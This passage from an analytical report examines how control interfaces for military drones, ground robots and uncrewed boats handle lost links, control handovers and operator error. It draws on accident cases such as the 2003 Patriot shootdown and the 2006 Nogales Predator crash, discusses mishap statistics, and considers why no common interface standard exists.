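Longer gaps create a worse problem, because old information can look current. Suppose the quadcopter reports its position while flying at 15 metres per second and then loses its link. Ninety seconds later it could be anywhere within 15 × 90 = 1,350 metres of that position, an area of 5.7 square kilometres, but many maps would still show it as a point. If 15 metres per second is its speed through the air, a wind of 5 metres per second could put it as far as 1,800 metres downwind.

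A frozen symbol is also easy to overlook. For *Human-Centered Command and Control of Future Autonomous Systems*, Cook and Smallman (2013) interviewed 27 experts on uncrewed vehicles and concluded that operators monitor mainly to detect problems and changes. A symbol that has stopped updating shows neither, and the symbol for a hovering drone would look the same.

Software makers already have ways to mark old positions. Esri's mapping toolkit greys out a location that may not be current, according to *Property IsLastKnown*. AGI's *Real Time 2D Graphics Attributes* describes separate display states for positions received, positions calculated from the last report, and vehicles that have dropped out. Kongsberg Geospatial's *Situational Awareness Data Volatility* explains how radar systems "coast" by estimating a lost aircraft's position for a while and then freezing it at the last estimate.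 A patent by Zellers, Breiholz and Koczo (2005), *Graphical symbology for depicting traffic position, navigation uncertainty, and data quality*, covers showing pilots how uncertain another aircraft's location is.

The technology is therefore available, but programs use conflicting conventions. A greyed symbol in one program marks the last place a machine reported, while a frozen symbol in another marks a place the machine may never have been. An operator who changes programs could look for the machine in the wrong place.

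An honest display would show:

- the last reported position, with its age counting up;
- the area the machine could have reached since then, given its speed, battery and the wind;
- its most likely position, given its lost-link behaviour;
- whether orders, reports or both are failing to get through;
- when the next report is due, or when the lost-link behaviour will begin.

The area alone soon becomes too large to be useful. After five minutes its radius is 4.5 kilometres and it covers 64 square kilometres, probably the whole of the soldier's map. The most likely position is more helpful, but only if the control station has the right lost-link plan. None of this detects a false navigation signal, which produces a recent but wrong position report. To detect one, the software would have to compare the satellite position with readings from the drone's other sensors and mark any disagreement.

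Hobbs, writing in the mid-2010s, knew of no published research on how best to help pilots track a link's present and predicted state. Some pilots judged the link by how "snowy" the camera picture looked. Designers therefore have little evidence on which of these items an operator under pressure would use.

### What a silent machine does next

Hobbs divides a lost link into stages. At first the aircraft keeps following its last order, because many interruptions are only milliseconds long. If an onboard timer runs out before the link returns, the aircraft begins its lost-link behaviour. In the final stage, the link returns and the pilot takes over again.

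The likely position of a silent machine therefore depends on its timer and its behaviour. Suppose the quadcopter is several kilometres from its launch point and flying directly away from it, and its timer runs for 20 seconds. The table shows where it would be 90 seconds after its last report, ignoring the time it takes to turn or brake.

| Lost-link behaviour | Position after 90 seconds | When it works well | Main danger |
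|---|---|---|---|
| Return | 750 metres back towards the launch point | The soldier has not moved | The drone leads the enemy to the launch point |
| Hover | 300 metres further on | The interruption is short | The battery runs down inside the jammed area |
| Land | 300 metres further on, on the ground or descending | The ground below is clear | People or water may be underneath |
| Continue | 1,350 metres further on | The plan allows for gaps | Nobody can stop the drone if circumstances change |
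| Attack within limits set beforehand | Anywhere the limits allow | No civilians can enter the area | The drone acts on facts that are out of date |

A soldier who expects the drone to return when it has in fact continued will be wrong by 2,100 metres.

The timer is hard to set. *The Cognitive Challenges of Flying a Remotely Piloted Aircraft* (Hobbs, Cardoza and Null, 2016) draws on 90 incidents collected from 23 pilots. One pilot was flying about 90 kilometres from the antenna when a mountain peak blocked the signal for about a second, and the aircraft went into its emergency mode. Another pilot's aircraft kept turning for home and wasting fuel, so the pilot set the timer to run for almost the whole mission. That solved the fuel problem but in effect changed the aircraft's behaviour from "return" to "continue", while a screen that showed only the name of the behaviour would still have displayed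 "return".

Lost-link procedures also go out of date, and Hobbs writes that pilots may have to update them as often as every ten minutes. In one incident a crew had not done so, and the aircraft would have flown into terrain if the link had failed. If each update takes 20 seconds, updating three machines on that schedule would take a tenth of a soldier's time. Small drones over flat ground need fewer updates, but a soldier who walks away from the launch point has a similar problem.

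Suppose the quadcopter's maker chose "return", the ground robot's maker "stop" and the boat's maker "continue". A jammer covering the river then cuts the links to all three machines at once. The soldier, who is most used to the quadcopter, waits for the boat to come back while it heads downstream towards friendly troops. Shively, Hobbs and colleagues (2015), in *Human performance considerations for Remotely Piloted Aircraft Systems (RPAS)*, warned the UN's civil aviation body that one failure could cut the links to several aircraft at once. They meant a broken communication facility, but a jammer would have the same effect.

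Even one machine can have several default responses to a lost link. A drone that relies on satellite navigation to return home can't do so if the enemy jams that too. According to a manual from the drone operator DroneUp, its aircraft will land if it loses both the link and satellite navigation, and may drift with the wind on the way down. After 15 seconds without a link, the pilot has to note the last known battery level, height, time, heading and speed, which a well-designed display would record automatically.

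Making every machine respond to a lost link in the same way would help operators predict what it will do, but in war it could also help the enemy. *System Considerations*, a reprinted US Navy manual, requires an automatic means of recovery whenever a link fails, so that operations stay predictable. That makes sense in shared airspace, where Shively and colleagues want both pilots and air traffic controllers to know what an aircraft will do. But Secret's unit found that some Russian drones turn back to the last place where they had a stable signal. By switching its jammer on and off, the unit can keep such a drone going back and forth until it runs out of fuel.

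It would be better to standardize how machines show their behaviour. A function standard could set the names of the behaviours and require every machine to show, before launch and on the map, which one it will follow and after how long. Commanders could then vary the behaviour without surprising their own operators. The Pentagon asks for something close to this in its orchestrator contest, but without a common vocabulary.

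### Handing over control

Hobbs describes three ways to pass control between two stations. Control may switch instantly. Both stations may be able to command the aircraft for a time ("make before you break"), which risks conflicting orders. Or the first station may shut off its link before the second establishes one ("break before you make"), which leaves the aircraft without a pilot for several seconds or longer. The US aviation regulator has ruled out such gaps for future flights in civil airspace. The international civil aviation manual allows only one station to be in control at a time, which Shively and colleagues read as apparently excluding an overlap. Together, the two positions leave only the instant switch.

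Pilots' reports show what people miss at these moments. One crew had an aircraft idling on the ground with its parking brake on, but the receiving station's controls were set to brake off and 80 per cent power. When control passed to that station, the engine revved up and the aircraft jumped its chocks. Another pilot pointed an antenna at an aircraft just to receive its picture, but the station's transmitters were still on and the pilot accidentally gained control of the aircraft. A display comparing the two stations' settings would have helped the first crew, and a clear sign of who was in control would have alerted the second pilot.

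The receiving operator also has to confirm that the aircraft is the right one. Shively and colleagues ask whether the operator should do this by switching its lights on and off or by moving a control surface. A soldier who used the lights at night would probably reveal the drone. But handovers can also help crews catch mistakes. The crew with the outdated lost-link plan learned that it was dangerously out of date because the next crew checked.

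With onboard guidance, the operator steers towards the target and marks it in the video, then software follows that part of the picture and steers the rest of the way. If the software takes over when the armed quadcopter is 300 metres from a truck, the drone flies by itself for 20 seconds. Jamming near the truck might block orders but not video, so the soldier could see children step out from behind it and be unable to call off the attack. Before handing over control, the soldier needs to see which object the software will follow, whether an abort order can still get through, and what the drone will do if it loses sight of the target.

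Orders given while a link is down can cause trouble when it returns. Hobbs warns that anything the pilot did to the controls during the interruption could cause a sudden change in the aircraft. Suppose the soldier pressed "land" several times while the quadcopter was out of contact over a field. If the station stored those orders and sends them when the link returns, the quadcopter may by then be over the river. Stations should therefore discard old movement orders or ask the soldier to confirm them. They should also show what the machine did during the interruption, so the soldier can decide whether the original plan still makes sense.

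Memories of incidents can show which mistakes people make but not how often. Of the 90 incidents that Hobbs and colleagues collected, 73 involved aircraft weighing at least 2,000 pounds, far larger than a soldier's quadcopter. Pankok, Bass and colleagues (2017), in *Considerations of Unmanned Aircraft System Procedures & Control Stations*, instead asked experienced pilots to review lists of tasks and walk through storyboards of flights. The pilots thought that most remote flying needs no more automation than flying from a cockpit, except when the link is lost. The team recommended an autonomous mode for lost links but said that its recommendations still needed testing in simulators with people at the controls.

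### Experience in Ukraine

Forces on both sides of the war in Ukraine have tried to protect their communication links. In September 2026, *20% to 70%* (Vivdych, 2026) reported that drones trailing a fibre-optic cable made up 70 per cent of those Ukraine's National Guard used, up from about a fifth. The cable gives an enemy no radio signal to jam, so the operator keeps a live picture and steers by hand to the end of the flight. The figure doesn't show how often these drones succeed, but it is good evidence that greater autonomy is not the only practical answer to jamming.

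Satellite internet also protects a link because the operator no longer depends on a nearby antenna. *Inside the Ukrainian drone unit controlling Russian-occupied Crimea’s highways* (Farrell, 2026) describes how a field crew assembles and launches the Zozulia, a heavy Ukrainian attack drone, while the control room can be anywhere in the country. Russia has put cameras on long-range attack drones and linked them through mesh networks, in which each drone can pass on signals for others, according to *'Very difficult to defeat'* (Moroziuk, 2026). Both arrangements let a person keep watching the target from far away.

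Other designs depend less on outside signals. Murdoch (2026) reports in *Russia equips Geran attack drones with image-based navigation using Google map imagery* that some Russian drones can compare the ground with stored terrain images, which makes them harder to mislead by jamming satellite signals.

The closest Ukrainian counterpart to one soldier controlling several machines is a cargo delivery system. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Multi-drone control* (2026) describes how the operator marks an area on a map and software plans collision-free routes for a group of drones. The drones take off one after another and fly without satellite positioning. The operator can switch between them with a click in a single interface, and takes manual control only in the final minutes. Attack drones with onboard guidance usually work the other way round, with a person flying first and software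 completing the approach. The manual stage limits how many cargo drones one operator can handle. If it takes three minutes, the operator can bring in only one drone every three minutes.

The ministry says the system helped one battalion double its deliveries within a month. But the ministry is promoting the system and does not give the number of deliveries, drones, operators or losses. The battalion might also have had more drones or better weather. The ministry overstates its case when it calls the drones "invulnerable" to electronic warfare, because it says they stay on course partly through secure communications, which an enemy can try to jam. It does not mention crews who have to use several makers' controllers, so the announcement can't show how much a common interface contributed.

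Secret offered more specific evidence that jamming works. He showed the reporters maps of Russian flight paths before and after his unit set up its equipment, and the later paths avoided the unit's position. The maps come from the unit itself, but they show a change in Russian flights, not just a user's opinion of the equipment.

Shared software is also spreading above the level of the individual drone. *Ukraine’s new Hryfon Zakhid runs the whole drone chain on one screen* (Mukhina, 2026) describes an app that lets one operator assign targets to drone crews from a tablet in real time, without using radio. The app gives crews a common way to receive targets, whatever they use to fly. Like a map of drones, it needs to show how old its information is, because a truck marked ten minutes ago may have driven off.

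Secret expects his soldiers to identify unfamiliar signals, try countermeasures on their own and share what works with other units. Thomas Withington, an analyst of electronic warfare, told the same reporters that "any advantage you get is temporary". A rule that every position be shown with how old it is would therefore last longer than a standard that described today's jamming in detail, which would soon be out of date.

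### Control set before launch

The interface still matters when the link is cut and a machine can finish its mission alone. The operator's only remaining control is the instructions given before launch, which are also entered through an interface. The live screen matters less, because the operator can't use it to stop a machine that can't receive orders, but it still affects how the soldier responds, such as by moving people out of the machine's way.

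When Russia attacked Kyiv with Shahed drones on 2 December 2026, one electronic system protected the city against drones guided by satellite and another against drones steered by radio, according to Serhii Beskrestnov, an adviser to Ukraine's president. He said the Shaheds were left with their onboard guidance and were attacking essentially "anywhere". They normally search for a target until their fuel runs out, he said, but Russia used a different procedure that day. *Jamming forces Russian drones to attack Kyiv chaotically* (The New Voice of Ukraine, 2026) reports that the attack killed nine people and injured 47. It also damaged four apartment buildings, the National Opera House and the German embassy. Beskrestnov advises one side and inferred the drones' behaviour from where they struck, so his explanation may be wrong. If it is right, jamming stopped operators from steering the drones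 but left the drones armed, and what they did next depended on choices made before launch.

Unlike a soldier who is out of contact, a jammed drone can act only on the part of the commander's intent that someone put into its software. The planning screen should therefore get at least as much testing as the live screen. Before launch, a tester could ask operators where the drone will be in minute ten if the link fails in minute four, and whether it could still attack.

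Some choices will remain hard even with an excellent interface. A rule that forbids attacks without a live link would protect children who come to the river unexpectedly, but it would also let an enemy stop the drone from attacking by jamming the link. The commander has to choose before launch, but could miss the choice entirely if the rule is set by a default hidden in a settings menu.

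## Accidents and losses in which the interface played a part

An investigator who blames a crash on an interface flaw, such as a default hidden in a settings menu, has to establish what the operator saw, what a better display would have shown, and that it would probably have changed the outcome. To blame the lack of a standard, the investigator must also show that a common design would have prevented the error.

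Suppose a soldier operating a boat on a river presses "stop" and the boat drifts into a pier. The interface is partly to blame if the screen read "stopped" while the boat was drifting and the soldier still had time to restart the engine. The lack of a standard is partly to blame only if, for example, the soldier had learned on another maker's boat that "stop" means staying in place. If every maker's screen used the same misleading word, a common design would not have prevented the accident.

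### The Patriot shootings of 2003

On the night of 22 March 2003, a US Army Patriot missile battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado returning to its base, killing both crew members. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarizes the Royal Air Force inquiry. The battery's radar display showed the symbol for an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar, coming straight at the Patriot crew. They sent an electronic "friend or foe" query and got no reply. They had about a minute to decide, and they fired in self-defence, as their rules allowed.

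The symbol was wrong because the Patriot's computer used very broad criteria, based on anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, and the descending Tornado met them. A better display might have shown that the label rested only on the aircraft's flight path and its failure to answer identification signals. That could have persuaded the crew to wait, and the inquiry found that the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft if they had. But the Army had trained its crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. Such training encourages automation bias, and a warning that the label was provisional might not have overcome it in the one minute the crew had.

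The inquiry listed the crew's isolation among the contributory factors, but not the Patriot's screen. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach their headquarters only by radio relay through a neighbouring battery. The inquiry thought that a wider picture of the airspace would have made them more likely to recognize the Tornado as friendly. The screen couldn't have shown data the crew didn't receive, but it could have shown that one of their checks was missing. The battery could send encrypted queries but lacked the codes for a simpler check that all coalition aircraft used.

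The clearest interface fault was in the Tornado. Its identification equipment had failed, most likely because of a power fault, and the cockpit gave no warning of some failures of this kind. The crew could follow the procedures for aircraft unable to identify themselves only if they knew about the failure, so the head of the RAF's Strike Command recommended a cockpit warning for every type of failure. That warning would probably have given the crew a chance to avoid the missile battery, although the inquiry also found the instructions for flying without identification misleading.

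A common screen for air-defence systems would not have prevented the shooting if it had displayed the same wrong symbol. A function standard might have helped by requiring every system to report when it can no longer identify itself or others.

A Patriot also shot down a US Navy jet during the war. The Register's *Patriot missile* (2004) reports that the pilot, Nathan White, was returning to the carrier Kitty Hawk. The AI Incident Database, which reproduces that article, records the case as a misclassification followed by approval to fire. This suggests the same pattern, but the entry is too brief to establish what the crew saw or what might have changed their decision.

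### Two identical consoles near Nogales

The evidence against the interface is stronger in a crash three years later. On 25 April 2006, a Predator B drone on a night patrol of the US border lost engine power and crashed near Nogales, Arizona, within 100 yards of a house. Nobody was hurt. The aircraft belonged to US Customs and Border Protection, not the military, but armed forces fly the same type.

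The control station had two consoles with identical-looking levers. The pilot normally flew from one console while another person operated the camera from the other. SKYbrary's *Q9, vicinity Nogales USA, 2006* explains that the same lever could do different things depending on which console controlled the aircraft. The table follows the official accident brief, which alph2z (2007) quoted on a pilots' forum.

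| Position of the lever | On the console flying the aircraft | On the console operating the camera |
|---|---|---|
| Forward | Opens the fuel valve | Opens the camera's iris |
| Middle | Closes the fuel valve and stops the engine | Locks the iris |
| Back | Turns the propeller blades edge-on to the wind | Closes the iris |

The pilot's console had locked up, and the pilot moved control to the camera operator's console without first matching the levers. According to AIN's *UA Accident Investigation Yields Safety Recommendations* (2007), the pilot told investigators he was "in a 'hurry'". The camera operator's lever was usually in the middle, which was harmless until that console took over the flying. The lever's position then triggered a fuel cutoff, and the engine stopped.

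The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) attributed the crash to the pilot's failure to use the checklist and the absence of a flight instructor. NTSB's *Public Meeting of October 16, 2007* (2007) adds repeated console lockups, poor maintenance and weak oversight as factors. The board also recommended changes to the interface. It wanted the manufacturer to prevent accidental engine shutdowns and to provide visual and audible warnings, ordered by urgency, when an engine stops or a console freezes.

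A better interface would probably have prevented this crash. It could have shown "fuel lever at cutoff" before the transfer, or blocked the transfer until the levers matched. Even a pilot in a hurry would have found a blocked transfer hard to ignore. Hobbs's collection includes an incident with much the same cause, in which a parked aircraft jumped its chocks when another station took control.

The case for a common design is harder to make here, because the two consoles already had one. They were in the same room and came from the same manufacturer, and their similarity hid the fact that the same lever controlled a camera setting on one and the fuel cutoff on the other. Opponents of a "common look and feel" described this danger at the 2004 workshop. Both consoles would have met a standard that fixed only the shape and position of levers. A useful standard would have required that a lever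 that can stop the engine never do anything else, or that a change of console never change what the engine is doing. The NTSB made 22 recommendations after the crash, and none called for a common console.

### The US Navy's drone boats

The US Navy had a series of failures while testing drone boats off California in 2025. The public evidence on these failures is much thinner, because it comes mostly from journalists and unnamed sources.

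In May, the Navy tried to launch about 30 boats running Lattice, Anduril's autonomy software. The boats rejected their inputs and idled, and crews were still towing them to shore at nine the next morning. Law in Action's *When Do You Know You Are a Clown* reproduces *The Wall Street Journal*'s account of the incident. The newspaper had seen a Navy follow-up report in which four sailors warned of "extreme risk to force" unless someone corrected and checked the software configuration immediately. The Navy said it had handled the exercise safely. When Reuters asked about failures in tests of Anduril's products, a spokesperson called them "isolated examples" among hundreds of tests.

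That account doesn't show what the operators' screens displayed. If they gave the reason for the rejection, the fault lay in the configuration, but if they showed 30 healthy boats, the interface made matters worse. A common message format would have helped only if the boats had misread the inputs, which the account doesn't establish either.

On 23 June, a support boat was towing a drone boat out of harbour, with the drone's engine in neutral and its autonomy switched off. The drone suddenly accelerated and capsized the support boat, throwing its captain into the water. A Navy spokesperson said a preliminary investigation had found that the drone received an "inadvertent command", according to DefenseScoop's *Navy experiment cut short after unmanned vessel flipped a support boat*.

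Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*, in a passage that appears in Isegoria's *The autonomy software wasn't supposed to be enabled until the boats were* (2026), reports that an operator on the dock accidentally disabled the lock that kept a boat out of autonomy mode. In that mode, the boat had to stay 80 metres from other objects, but it was tied to one. It pulled away, swerved across the front of a towboat and capsized it, then turned back towards the towboat's captain in the water. Another captain put his boat between them, and a third towboat pulled the man out.

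The interface was probably partly to blame, since it let one mistaken command remove an important safeguard. The remedies support this. According to Manson, engineers added a physical button to block such commands and made the boats display their mode prominently. The button would probably have prevented the accident. The mode display might have given the captain a few seconds' warning, but he had no way to take control of the drone.

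Two companies' software controlled the same type of boat in the tests, so a common rule would have been useful, such as one requiring somebody beside the boat to press a button before any company's software could take over. The accident is good evidence for a safeguard on every boat. It isn't evidence for identical screens, because Manson doesn't report that the dock operator had confused one company's controls with the other's.

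In July, a Saronic drone boat stalled during another test. While officials tried to fix a software problem, a boat from its rival BlackSea hit it from the side, vaulted over its deck and landed back in the water. Reuters, which obtained videos of the collision, reported that software failures and human error combined to cause both this accident and the June one. Its source also mentioned communication breakdowns between the boats' onboard systems and the outside companies' autonomy software, which a message standard might address but a standard for screens would not. This account of the causes came from a single unnamed person, and the Pentagon didn't answer questions about the cause. The Pentagon had indefinitely paused a contract worth nearly $20 million with L3Harris, whose software was running the boat in the June accident.

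### A civilian inquiry in 2026

An NTSB inquiry into a civilian accident discusses the operator's role more fully than the Navy's public statements do. *NTSB Calls for New Rules for Uncrewed Vessels After Lake Erie Collision* (Schuler, 2026) describes how a motorboat ran into a small uncrewed research vessel in August 2024. The vessel belonged to NOAA, the US ocean and weather agency. It was holding its position automatically, returning whenever it drifted more than 150 feet from its set point, but it could not assess nearby traffic or get out of the way. A remote pilot was watching from shore, but the NTSB judged this monitoring passive and insufficient for the conditions.

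The accident shows the weakness of supervisory control. The vessel's mode required someone to watch for traffic, but neither the software nor the pilot was doing so effectively. A better display might have shown the motorboat approaching, but only if the vessel had sensors that could detect it. The NTSB told NOAA to match its monitoring to each vessel's autonomy, surroundings and mode. This is in effect a performance requirement, and it would be sensible for military boats too.

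The board also found that no industry-wide standards covered how easily others can detect such vessels, how they avoid collisions or how safely they navigate. It asked the US Coast Guard to write some. In this case an official inquiry did connect an accident with missing standards, but mainly standards for the vessel rather than for the pilot's screen. The vessel showed only about a foot of hull above the water and had no horn.

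### What the mishap statistics count

Single cases can't show how common interface problems are, so researchers have tried to measure this by sorting accident reports. Their results vary widely. Aviation Today's *Learning from UAV Mishaps* (2005) reports that the Pentagon found human error in 17 per cent of drone mishaps, other studies found it in 34 to 51 per cent, and an Air Force study found it in 60 per cent.

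Many of these studies use the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System, or HFACS. It sorts the human causes of an accident into four levels:

- unsafe acts, such as pressing the wrong switch;
- the conditions that preceded them, such as fatigue;
- unsafe supervision;
- decisions by the organization, such as buying poor equipment.

One crash can have causes at several levels, so a study that counts every human contribution will find human causes in a larger share of crashes than one that assigns each crash a single main cause.

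Waraich's doctoral thesis, *Heterogeneous Design Approach for Ground Control Stations to Marginalize Human Factors Mishaps* (2013), collects the shares of human-factors mishaps that earlier studies attributed to the control station itself, to matters such as the layout of controls and the angle of displays. The last column of the table multiplies each share by the proportion of all mishaps that involved human factors, to give the control station's share of all mishaps.

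| Study | Mishaps involving human factors | Of those, involving the control station's design | Control station's share of all mishaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thompson and Tvaryanas, 2005: 221 mishaps in four US services, 1994–2003 | 60% | 25% | 15% |
| Rogers and others, 2004 | 69% | 16% | 11% |
| Tvaryanas and Thompson, 2008: 95 Predator mishaps and incidents, 1997–2005 | 50% | 19% | About 10% |

The control station was a factor in roughly one in ten to one in seven mishaps. According to Waraich's abstract, human factors are involved in up to 69 per cent of mishaps, and up to 25 per cent of those are due to the control station. Multiplying these figures gives 17 per cent, but they come from different studies, and none of the studies found that result.

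The table leaves out an Army study that Waraich also cites, because the thesis misreports it. In *The Role of Human Causal Factors in U.S. Army Unmanned Aerial Vehicle Accidents*, Manning, Rash and colleagues (2004) examined Army accidents between 1995 and 2003 and found human error in 18 of them, about 32 per cent. In about 61 per cent of those 18, an individual had done something unsafe. Waraich gives 61 per cent as the share of all mishaps that involved human factors, nearly double the true figure. The thesis also attributes 19 per cent of the human-factors cases to the control station. That would be 3.4 of the 18 accidents, so the figure must come from a different kind of count.

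The share of accidents involving human factors also varies by type of aircraft. Williams (2004), in *A Summary of Unmanned Aircraft Accident/Incident Data*, found that human factors played a part in 21 per cent of accidents with one type of military drone and 68 per cent with another. For most types, mechanical and electrical failures caused more accidents than people did. A fleet with unreliable engines will have a low share of human error even if its interface is poor, and the share will rise when the engines improve. Williams also concluded that an analysis of the interfaces and procedures could have predicted many of the accidents. This is more useful to a buyer than the percentages, because it means some of these faults were detectable before any aircraft crashed.

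The sorting also depends heavily on judgement. In August 2006, a Predator pilot at Creech Air Force Base in Nevada tried to retract the landing gear, pressed the wrong switch and shut off the engine. The U.S. Air Force's *Predator accident report released* attributes the crash to pilot error. Waraich describes a very similar accident, quite possibly the same one, and blames the manufacturer for putting the landing-gear button in an awkward place on the joystick. Both explanations can be true. HFACS originally placed poor equipment design only among the organization's decisions, while the Pentagon's later version also lists it among the conditions that precede an unsafe act, so an analyst using the later version has two categories under which to record the awkward button. Manning and colleagues acknowledge that their sorting was partly subjective and that other researchers might have concluded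 differently.

Human error does not necessarily involve the interface, either. Manning and colleagues mention a Predator that iced up over Bosnia in 1999 and lost engine power. According to the accident report, its pilots had concentrated too much on the weather and communicated poorly with each other. A study would rightly count this as human error, but the accident gives no reason to change the interface.

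### Control stations as computer workstations

Waraich proposed applying an existing standard for office computers, ANSI/HFES-100, to drone control stations, which increasingly look like office computers. Because the standard already exists, armed forces could adopt it quickly. It sets measurable rules for keyboards, mice, trackballs, joysticks, touch screens and displays, and for furniture and lighting. Waraich compared the input devices and displays of 20 US military control stations with those the standard covers, in normal and emergency operation, and found them up to 98 per cent similar. The published version of the research, *Minimizing Human Factors Mishaps in Unmanned Aircraft Systems*, argues that the commercial standard may be a good solution because standards specific to drones are "years away from development".

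The thesis supports this with accidents in which the problem was physical:

- In 2001, an operator misread the airspeed because of glare on a display that could not be tilted, and the drone landed too fast.
- In 2005, glare led another operator to misread the landing confirmation and shut off the engine in mid-air, destroying a $4.35 million drone.
- In 2009, an operator using a trackball just after landing hit a key on the keyboard beside it. This changed the drone's destination, and it veered off the landing strip.
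- In 2010, a drone's wing hit the runway when the operator's joystick moved to the left. The operator had a strained elbow from a badly placed armrest, and a sudden pain may have caused the movement.

Waraich reports that the manufacturers had not applied ergonomic standards to any of these stations. The two glare accidents and the keyboard accident are fairly strong evidence for a common standard, because rules on glare and spacing would probably have prevented the mistakes. The armrest case is weaker evidence, because investigators could not establish that pain caused the operator to move the joystick.

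The 98 per cent figure is much less persuasive, because it measures how similar the equipment is, not how many accidents the standard would prevent. Nobody in the study flew with a station before and after it met the standard. An operator with a comfortable mouse can still send "land" to the wrong drone. The rules on input devices and displays would not have given the Nogales lever a single function or locked the drone boat's autonomy mode. The 20 stations also excluded the smallest class of drones, whose controllers soldiers use standing up, in the rain and with gloves on, so an office standard is a poor fit for users such as the soldier at the river.

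The US military's MIL-STD-1472 was already in force when all four accidents happened, so they also don't prove that a standard was missing. If manufacturers ignored existing standards, a new one would help only if buyers enforced it.

### Losses and near misses outside the record

All these studies depend on what armed forces record and release. Manning and colleagues warn that some Army accidents may be missing from their sample because drones were once classified. Waraich found no central Pentagon database of drone mishaps in 2013, because each service kept its own. Waraich also notes that many investigation reports stay confidential.

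Accidents involving cheap drones are especially easy to miss. Waraich explains that many smaller types cost less than $100,000 and that repairs could stay below the $20,000 threshold at which all the services had to report a mishap. Only the Army also had to report less costly ones. The official record therefore covers large, expensive aircraft better than the small machines for which soldiers now carry several controllers. It is also dated. *A Review of US Army Unmanned Aerial Systems Accidents* (Kelley, Curry and Feltman, 2020) covers 288 accidents, many more than the earlier Army study, but the last of them happened in 2015. None of these samples can show how operators cope with orchestrators or with dozens of machines at once.

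Interface problems are even harder to detect in wartime losses. When a quadcopter falls behind enemy lines, nobody recovers it or interviews the operator under oath. The operator may not know whether a jammer, an empty battery or a mistaken order brought it down. An army that loses many drones a day will probably attribute most of the losses to enemy action or bad luck, so a confusing screen could contribute to hundreds of them without any report mentioning it.

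The errors that operators catch in time are missing too. One drone operator told Waraich of entering wrong commands at least a dozen times in five years, often because the display was mounted too high to check comfortably. The operator usually noticed when the aircraft behaved oddly, and had enough height to correct the mistake. A soldier flying a quadcopter at forty metres would have much less time to notice. The services didn't require the operator to report these errors, and nobody analysed the record of them in the aircraft's data log.

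Armed forces could use those logs to count how often operators cancel or reverse an order within a few seconds, and so compare interfaces without waiting for crashes. The count would include changes of mind as well as mistakes, so they would have to interview a sample of the operators to tell the two apart. It would still provide far more cases than the accident reports do, and it would cover the small drones that those reports leave out.

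## Why no common interface has been agreed

NATO's members ratified a common set of messages for uncrewed aircraft in 2002, but no comparable agreement covers what the operator sees and does. Because the same governments and many of the same manufacturers had a stake in both, a convincing explanation for the missing interface standard should also account for the agreement on messages. Engineers, officials and researchers have offered seven main explanations, some of which apply equally to messages and screens.

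### Different machines and changing technology

One argument against a common interface is that a single design would suit most operators badly, because a good interface fits its task and the tasks of flying a drone and steering a boat differ. Both premises are true. Landing a Predator by hand has little in common with watching a Global Hawk land itself, and a screen built for a shelter full of consoles is no use to a soldier wearing gloves.

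But Alicia and colleagues found that the tasks of those two aircraft's operators, though different, have most of their parts in common. Hobbs and Shively, in *Human Factor Challenges of Remotely Piloted Aircraft*, describe similar work at NASA on civil drones. That work started from the US aviation regulator's assumptions about future flights, including that every aircraft will have a pilot who can take control at any time in normal operation. Whatever the aircraft, that pilot has to confirm that the link is to the right one and monitor the link's strength.

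The regulator also assumed that drones would not normally fly autonomously, so NASA's list of common tasks doesn't directly apply to the soldier at the river. That soldier still has to stop each machine, check its mode and know what it will do without a link. The differences between machines explain why no force has imposed one complete screen, but not why no standard defines the few functions that all the machines share.

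The other technical argument is that an early standard would leave soldiers with poor designs after better ones existed, because a standard takes years to write and revise while designers keep improving interfaces. Hobbs and Shively wanted NASA's guidelines to avoid "premature standardization on evolving technologies", since rules written too early may not fit the technology once it matures. The hardware rules in the 2011 profile for ground robots became outdated in this way.

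Hobbs and Shively still considered it unacceptable to field an immature system and learn its flaws from accidents, and they thought existing cockpit principles would have prevented some of the known problems. Rather than wait, they proposed writing rules that would go out of date slowly. Such a rule might specify what pilots must be able to do, such as turn the aircraft on to a heading that air traffic control gives them, or require an alert when the link fails but leave its form to the designer. Rules on layout, colour and menus go out of date much sooner.

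The fear that standards would freeze designs helped keep further software rules out of MIL-STD-1472, and it explains well why rules on layout are missing. It can't explain why nobody has defined "stop", which can mean the same thing whether soldiers press a button or say a word. Radio links and image formats have also changed quickly, and NATO dealt with that by issuing new editions of its standards.

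### Suppliers who profit and buyers who rarely pay

A maker can profit when its drone works only with its own controller, because a customer who wants another maker's drone must also buy new controllers and retrain the operators. A common interface would make it easier for that customer to switch. Buyers could pay makers to accept this, but the office that buys one drone would bear the cost while other offices got much of the benefit. Suppose a common interface would add $2 million to the cost of a quadcopter programme and save four other programmes $1 million each in training. The army would save $2 million overall, but the quadcopter programme would spend $2 million more and get none of the savings.

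*The challenge of controlling proliferating unmanned aircraft* (Wilson, 2017) lists the need to abandon proprietary elements and to trust other companies' software among the barriers to common controllers. US defence slides from 2018, published by NDIA, attribute higher lifetime costs and difficult upgrades to closed systems with proprietary interfaces. These sources are evidence that closed systems cost buyers money, but not that makers have blocked a standard. Many makers have helped write message rules, including those in the US Army's drone profiles.

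The commercial argument helps explain why messages were easier to agree on than screens. A maker can comply with STANAG 4586 and still keep its private format and its own displays, which give customers a reason to stay. It would lose more of that advantage with a common screen.

A large customer can still insist on the screen it wants, as the US Army did in the German trial, so suppliers' interests are an obstacle mainly when buyers don't insist. Buyers seldom insist, and a good reason for this is the split between who pays and who benefits.

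### Separate buyers with nobody above them

Each service and each ally buys its own machines and prefers the design it already has, and nobody can order all of them to change. Kingsley Fregene of Lockheed Martin told Wilson in 2017 that separate committees were working on air, ground and maritime vehicles and that somebody needed to bring their work together. Yamada and Schaefer wrote in *Without a Standard for Autonomy, the U.S. Military Will Get Lost* (2025) that each US service still followed its own frameworks and that allies' standards complicated matters further.

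An interface standard also needs an owner who stays long enough to test, revise and enforce it, but authority over autonomous systems keeps moving between offices. In February 2017 the US Navy disbanded its year-old Unmanned Warfare Systems Directorate and spread the work among other offices, Wilson reports. In August 2026 it put one manager in charge of robotic and autonomous systems to correct "years of fragmented requirements", according to the U.S. Navy's *Department of the Navy Establishes Direct Reporting Portfolio Manager* (2026).

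Allies may be unable to read each other's specifications. The U.S. Army treats the full texts of its drone profiles as export-controlled and releases them only to eligible recipients, so a European manufacturer could struggle to obtain the specifications it needs to make a drone work with an American control station.

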